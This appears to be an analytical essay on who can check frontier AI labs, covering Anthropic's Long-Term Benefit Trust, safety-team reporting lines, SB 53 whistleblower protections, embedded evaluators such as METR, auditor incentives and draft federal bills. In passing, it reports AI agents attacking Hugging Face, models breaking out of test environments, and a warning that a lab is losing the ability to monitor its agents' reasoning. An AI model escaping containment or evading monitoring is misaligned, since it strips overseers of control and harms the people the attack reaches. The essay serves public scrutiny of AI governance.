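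A large enough supermajority of stockholders could change Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust without the trustees' consent. A LessWrong post, *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, pointed out that the trust exists to act against people with enormous financial incentives, so it would be easy to write rules that left it powerless in practice, even without meaning to.

When Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, the power to dissolve the trust shifted towards the founders. The seven co-founders hold 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters through a single special share (Financial Express, *Anthropic IPO*). Dissolving the trust requires the approval of all seven and a majority vote among shareholders with voting rights, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). This is an improvement because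 outside investors can no longer dissolve the trust alone, but the people who can dissolve it include the chief executive, whom the trust's directors are supposed to oversee.

Roberto Tallarita, a law professor at Harvard, told NPR that if the trust's directors wanted to hold back a very advanced model for a couple of months of extra tests, the founders and employees could ally against the trustees and neutralise their control. Employees hold an estimated $232 billion of equity, so a delay that took 10% off the share price would cost them about $23 billion. OpenAI's staff had less than that at stake in 2023. But a single co-founder can save the trust by refusing, and a listed company could hardly abolish its safety trust unnoticed during a dispute.

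The trust's majority is also less secure than NPR's count of four trust appointees among seven directors suggests. HeadTopics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*, which relays an Associated Press report, says the trust elects three directors outright and nominates a seventh, who may hold the deciding vote but cannot join or leave the board without the consent of a nominating committee that the founders are likely to control. Reuters' *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Anthropic is using an exemption from Nasdaq's rules to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on that committee. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* notes that the trust cannot dismiss the chief executive itself. The directors it elects would have to outvote the others, and they may need the vote of the seventh director, whom the founders had the chance to reject.

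Before the share sale, the trust had not used all its power. Jay Kreps, one of its four directors, resigned in May, and his seat was still empty on 7 October, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026). That left the trust's appointees holding three of the six occupied seats, and the chief executive could break ties. loops also complained that the trust agreement was not public, so outsiders could not check what the trustees were allowed to do. The trustees do receive advance notice of some actions, such as the transfer of a sufficiently capable model to someone else.

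It is unclear whether the trustees would recognise a dangerous decision. Chris Stubbs, a Harvard astrophysicist, joined them in October (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. He expects the founders to run the company until enough of them have left, and the trust to run it after that.

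Anthropic and OpenAI's business are both public benefit corporations, whose directors must balance profit against a stated public purpose. This protects directors who want to be careful. In La Nación's *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis gives the example of Twitter's board. Elon Musk offered so much more than advisers thought the company was worth that the directors would have breached their duty by refusing, whatever they thought of him as an owner. Directors of a public benefit corporation could have weighed things other than the price. But the status does little to restrain directors who want to hurry. Under Delaware law, only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue over the balance, and the people the mission is meant to benefit cannot. A public benefit corporation must report on its public benefit only every other year, and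 only to shareholders, according to HeadTopics' *Anthropic’s massive IPO is a stress test for public benefit corporations*. In the same article, New York City's comptroller, Mark Levine, complained that the founders' control leaves shareholder activists no way to hold the company accountable.

### Where safety teams report

A lab's own safety staff see more than any director, but they usually work for the people whose decisions they examine. Those people can deny a team the resources it needs without dismissing anyone. In 2023 OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to the Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI far more capable than people. When Jan Leike, who led the team with Sutskever, resigned in May 2024, he complained that it had been "struggling for compute". OpenAI then closed the team and said it was integrating the work across its research.

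In 2026 Google moved its 90-person AI responsibility team out of DeepMind and into global affairs, the department that handles public policy and relations with governments. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety* reports concern that the team would lose access, independence and some of its ability to detect threats. One advantage of the move is that the team no longer answers to managers who want to release DeepMind's next model. But it will probably hear about problems later and may see less. Global affairs also has its own conflict of interest, because findings that embarrass the company make the department's work harder.

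International banking guidelines recommend that a bank remove its chief risk officer only with the approval of its board or risk committee, and that it generally disclose the removal. A lab could give its head of safety the same protection, along with the right to meet directors without the chief executive present. She would still depend on colleagues for information, but they could not quietly replace her for requesting it.

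### Staff who speak up

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A lab may not punish them for reporting that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk, or that it has broken the act. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage. Employees can report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, their own superiors or a colleague with the authority to investigate. The largest developers must also offer an anonymous channel and brief their directors on the reports every quarter. If an employee shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway.

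OpenAI's dismissals of October 2026 show how much this leaves uncovered. The company dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang in simultaneous meetings. Korbak had been its main technical contact with METR during the investigation of the attack on Hugging Face. He wrote that OpenAI told him he was dismissed for how he had communicated with METR, but did not specify what he had said or when, and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added, in a post that The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) quotes. He believed OpenAI had really dismissed him because he had warned for months that it was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think.

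Balesni said OpenAI told him that he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked the company's intellectual property, and he denied doing so. Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* reports that the researchers defended him in a letter to OpenAI's safety bodies. They said he had been working with other companies on commitments to keep models monitorable, and had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. They also urged OpenAI to keep its promise to let outside assessors in. Wang warned those still at the company that they could be next.

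OpenAI's research leaders replied on 9 October that a thorough investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and a significant breach of trust beyond what the letter described. They did not say what the breach was, because OpenAI generally keeps employment matters private. They said the firings had nothing to do with raising safety concerns, that OpenAI had never dismissed anyone for doing so, and that contracts with outside assessors were nearly final. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* carries the statement at length.

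Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, found the reasons given for dismissing three people at the same hour weak and suspiciously different from one another. He also cites a Wall Street Journal report that the dismissals came from a leak investigation. That would explain the timing, and it fits OpenAI's account better than his suspicion that the reasons were a pretext.

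Both sides could be partly right. Researchers whose job is to talk to outsiders have many more chances to break a confidentiality rule, so a company could apply the rule honestly and still dismiss mainly the people who deal with evaluators. Silicon UK's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* reports that in 2024 OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, who had both worked on the Superalignment team, over alleged leaks. Five dismissals in two and a half years are too few to establish retaliation, but they may have made people more careful about what they say. Balesni reported that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their personal phones.

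SB 53 might protect Korbak's warnings to his own managers, if he described a danger specific enough to meet the law's test. It would not protect what he told METR, because private evaluators are not on the law's list of people staff can report to. The obvious fix is to add them, at least where the lab has invited them in. A neutral review of the evidence would also help. The Safety and Security Committee, to which the researchers had addressed their letter, among others, could examine OpenAI's file and announce whether the evidence supported the dismissals, without publishing anyone's private messages.

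### Evaluators with desks inside the lab

Dario Amodei called for a slower pace of development in September 2026. As a first step, he proposed embedding outside evaluators in the labs, with "employee-like access", so they could verify that a company was keeping its safety commitments. Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

Anthropic acted on this within weeks. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes the terms the company announced on 15 October. Six METR employees have Anthropic laptops, office space and roughly the same access as the company's own risk assessment teams, but they cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about risks, incidents and practices, but it can demand narrow redactions. METR can dispute these in public as long as it doesn't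 reveal the redacted material.

Anthropic is setting up three levels of access for outside evaluators, and only METR is on the highest. The biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, on the lowest, is reviewing one chapter of the August Risk Report and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Days before the announcement, Reuters had reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking significant control over what reviewers could publish, for fear of exposing trade secrets. Anthropic became more open as the talks went on. Its terms for METR look more generous than those Apollo Research accepted at OpenAI in November, which make it hard for Apollo to use what employees say.

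Anthropic compared METR's role to that of the inspectors whom regulators station permanently in the largest banks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*. METR's access is comparable, but its staff are there at Anthropic's invitation. A bank inspector is a public official whom the bank did not choose and cannot send away, and the bank breaks the law if it hides records from her.

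Even bank supervisors can find problems without getting them fixed. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, it had 31 supervisory findings outstanding, about three times as many as similar banks, and the Federal Reserve's review concluded that supervisors had not acted forcefully enough. In *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026), Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, says that outside testers can likewise spot problems with AI but "can't change companies' behavior" without other tools. She would add measurement standards, a way to tell outsiders about failed checks, a duty to fix what evaluators find, and a clear allocation of responsibilities.

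### Who pays the auditor

Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture, rather than METR, as its first embedded evaluator. Faculty, Accenture's AI business, is to lead the work, and Anthropic pays for it directly. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic and Accenture have also run a joint business group since December 2025. A group of evaluators published an open letter arguing that nobody with significant other business with a lab should assess it.

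The letter has history on its side. In 2000 Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other services. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act later barred auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to companies they audit. (Accenture began as Andersen's consulting arm.)

Removing the side business may not be enough, because an auditor who depends on a client to hire it again next year also has a reason to please that client. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, tested this with the environmental regulator in Gujarat, India, where industrial plants hire private firms to measure their pollution. For about half of 473 plants, the regulator assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had engineers repeat some of their measurements. Under the ordinary system, auditors reported that 7%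 of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, while repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Auditors under the new rules were 80% less likely to pass a plant falsely, and the plants they audited reduced their pollution.

The experiment changed several things at once, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from changing how the auditors were paid. Smoke can also be measured with an instrument and compared with a legal limit, whereas auditors of an AI lab must judge whether safeguards are adequate, with few agreed standards. That probably makes the problem worse, because a generous judgement is much harder to expose than a false reading.

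American states have begun to require audits but still let labs choose their auditors. Illinois's SB 315 requires outside audits of the developers it covers, so those labs can't stop inviting auditors in. A registry of auditors like California's could keep out firms that lack the skills, but it would do little about an auditor's wish to be rehired unless someone other than the client chose from the list. Paying auditors from a common fund and assigning them at random would cost little compared with training a model, though there would be few qualified evaluators to choose from.

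### The accord and the standards body

On 29 September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord at the White House. It commits them to internal controls, a board committee and an independent external auditor or evaluator. President Trump praised the executives for their "tremendous self-policing", according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). The accord is voluntary, and no one can enforce it. A signatory picks its own auditor, decides what the auditor may see, and can drop the arrangement. The accord might still matter indirectly, because a company that falsely claims to honour it could be misleading its customers, and regulators can act on that.

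In July, Demis Hassabis proposed a more durable check, an American-led standards body that would test advanced models before release. He modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), and by September Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing such a body. FINRA is a private organisation funded by the brokerages it regulates, but a brokerage that deals with the public generally has to belong, FINRA can fine or expel it, and a federal agency oversees FINRA. Labs could leave an AI standards body that lacked those features as soon as a test went badly. If it had them, it would be less vulnerable than an auditor who works for one client, because no single lab could end its funding.

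Also in September, Elon Musk suggested that American and Chinese labs test one another's models. Rivals have the expertise to find faults and a strong incentive to look for them. They also have a reason to exaggerate them, and a lab would have to show its model to competitors before customers saw it.

### Fines, and the power to stop a model

The European Commission can act without a lab's consent. Since August 2026 it has been able to fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, or €15 million if that is higher. For a lab with a turnover of $30 billion, the maximum would be $900 million, while California's SB 53 allows at most $1 million per violation. The Commission can also demand documents, evaluate a model itself and require a company to restrict it or withdraw it from the European market. But it cannot stop the company from training or using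 the model in California.

In the United States, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft bill in June. It would require the largest developers to hire licensed auditors every six months and give them full access to records, staff and systems, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. In exchange, the bill would bar states for three years from regulating how companies build AI, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). Obernolte and Trahan later introduced the FRONTIER Act, which OpenAI supports. It would require labs to embed outside evaluators and let the government halt the deployment of dangerous models. Senators were preparing their own bill, as The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* reports. Congress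 had passed none of these when it left for the midterm elections.

A regulator with such powers would still need people who understood the models. The June draft would give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal office in charge, $300 million over three years. In the autumn, OpenAI was spending at a rate of over $180 million a year to search its own records for past incidents, almost twice what the office would get annually. Officials could borrow expertise from groups such as METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, but those groups are small and the labs want the same people. A regulator might do better to require companies to prove their safeguards work than to look for the flaws itself.

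### Anthropic's draft bill

In October Politico revealed that Anthropic had been showing lawmakers a draft federal bill. The bill would let the government block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of harm on the scale SB 53 calls catastrophic. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Only the Commerce Department could act, and it would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington, according to Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. Evaluators registered with the department would examine the labs, which could pay them as long as the fee did not depend on the result. The bill would also override state rules on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington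 halts dangerous AI*. That would probably end the Illinois audits.

Wiblin calls this a brake that "seems designed to be very hard to pull". By his account, the government would have to explain how and when the model could cause a catastrophe and prove that no milder measure would work. The judge would not have to defer to the regulator. An order would expire after 45 days, and the government would have to prove the whole case again to renew it, so it would have to win nine times to keep a model switched off for a year. Wiblin is unsure whether a credible 10% chance of human extinction next year would count as imminent.

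Wiblin's main objection is that a single official would decide whether to go to court. If the Commerce Secretary did nothing, the draft would apparently leave California unable to act even if everyone in its government expected a disaster. The clause that lists this power isn't connected to the part that overrides state law, so he is inferring what the drafters intended. He suggests letting state attorneys general petition the same court, which would keep the judge as a safeguard against abuse without making action depend on one official.

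Anthropic has reasons to fear a government that can switch off models at will. In June, months after its clash with the Pentagon, export controls forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks. Wiblin accepts this and sees it as a reason to leave power with the states. A spokesperson told Reuters that the draft reflects proposals Anthropic had already published. The spokesperson said it would let the government "block or deter dangerous deployments" and would make testing and independent evaluation compulsory. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called it "pretty reasonable" and said it went further than other labs had, though it was weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

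After the criticism, Amodei conceded that Anthropic could have handled the matter better and attributed the problem to communication. Anthropic promised to rewrite the section on state law so that states could set standards for evaluators and regulate whether models have kill switches. According to Wiblin, Anthropic had not offered to let states halt the training or use of a model. Anthropic had written in June that states should keep full authority unless there was a strong federal law, so whether it has changed its position depends on whether a law this hard to use counts as strong.

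### Pressure from the public

Wiblin uses the episode to argue for a larger and better organised effort to shame labs that behave badly. He wants staff to object loudly and sometimes resign, journalists to investigate, and experts to explain what a company has done and why it is wrong. He argues that legislation is slow while AI is moving fast. He thinks pressure works because many people at the labs want to do the right thing, and because managers dread staff deciding they work for the bad guys and recruits going elsewhere.

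Anthropic's promise to rewrite its bill supports him, since no regulator or court had asked for it. But the concession was partial, and the company gave up little by making it. At Google, pressure from Turner and hundreds of colleagues did not stop a contract that was worth money and had government backing. Pressure also falls hardest on labs that hire people who care about safety, and critics have less to hold a company to if it has never promised much. If each scandal causes the most departures and worry at the most cautious labs, the least cautious ones may gain.

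The public also depends on others for information. People could object to the draft bill only after Politico obtained a copy, and they learned how many agents had attacked Hugging Face only after METR gained access to OpenAI. Supporters of public pressure therefore have an interest in protecting whistleblowers and evaluators, who supply much of this information.

### The checks compared

| Check | What it can see | What it can stop | Who can remove or weaken it | Position in late 2026 |
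|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Reports from staff, and more on request | A release | The foundation's board picks its members; the two states can agree to change its powers | In place |
| Anthropic's trust | Briefings and advance notice of some actions | Nothing directly; it elects and removes directors | All seven co-founders with a majority of shareholder votes | In place |
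| Safety staff | Most of what happens in their own area | Usually nothing | Their managers, within limits set by SB 53 | SB 53 in force |
| METR at Anthropic | Roughly what Anthropic's risk teams see | Nothing | Anthropic | Began in October |
| Compulsory state audits | What the law entitles an auditor to see | Nothing, unless a regulator acts on the findings | The state legislature, or Congress by overriding it | Illinois has passed SB 315 |
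| White House accord | What the lab shows its auditor | Nothing | Each company that signed | Signed in September; voluntary |
| Hassabis's standards body | Models before release | Depends on whether membership is compulsory | The labs, if they alone create and fund it | Labs were discussing it in September |
| European Commission | Documents and models on demand | Sale and use in the EU | EU lawmakers; courts can annul its decisions | Can fine since August |
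| Court order under Anthropic's draft | The Commerce Department's evidence | A model, for 45 days at a time | Congress | A draft under revision |
| Public pressure | What others disclose | Nothing directly | Nobody, though attention fades | Active |

The people who see most of a lab's work have very little power to stop it, and most of those who could stop a model know only what others send them. Connecting the two groups would help more than strengthening either alone. The best idea in Anthropic's draft, a small step in that direction, would require an evaluator who finds an imminent risk to tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours.

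The warning signs before the attack on Hugging Face would probably not have triggered that duty. In May 2026, an evaluator at OpenAI might have noticed that models were breaking out of their test environments. But the attack that followed killed no one and caused far less than $1 billion of damage, so she could not honestly have reported an imminent catastrophe. A high threshold makes sense for switching off a model that millions of people use, but a much lower one would be enough for requiring a response. If a model escaped from a test, for example, the evaluator could notify the board's safety committee and the regulator, and an executive would have to explain in writing within a few days why the tests should continue.
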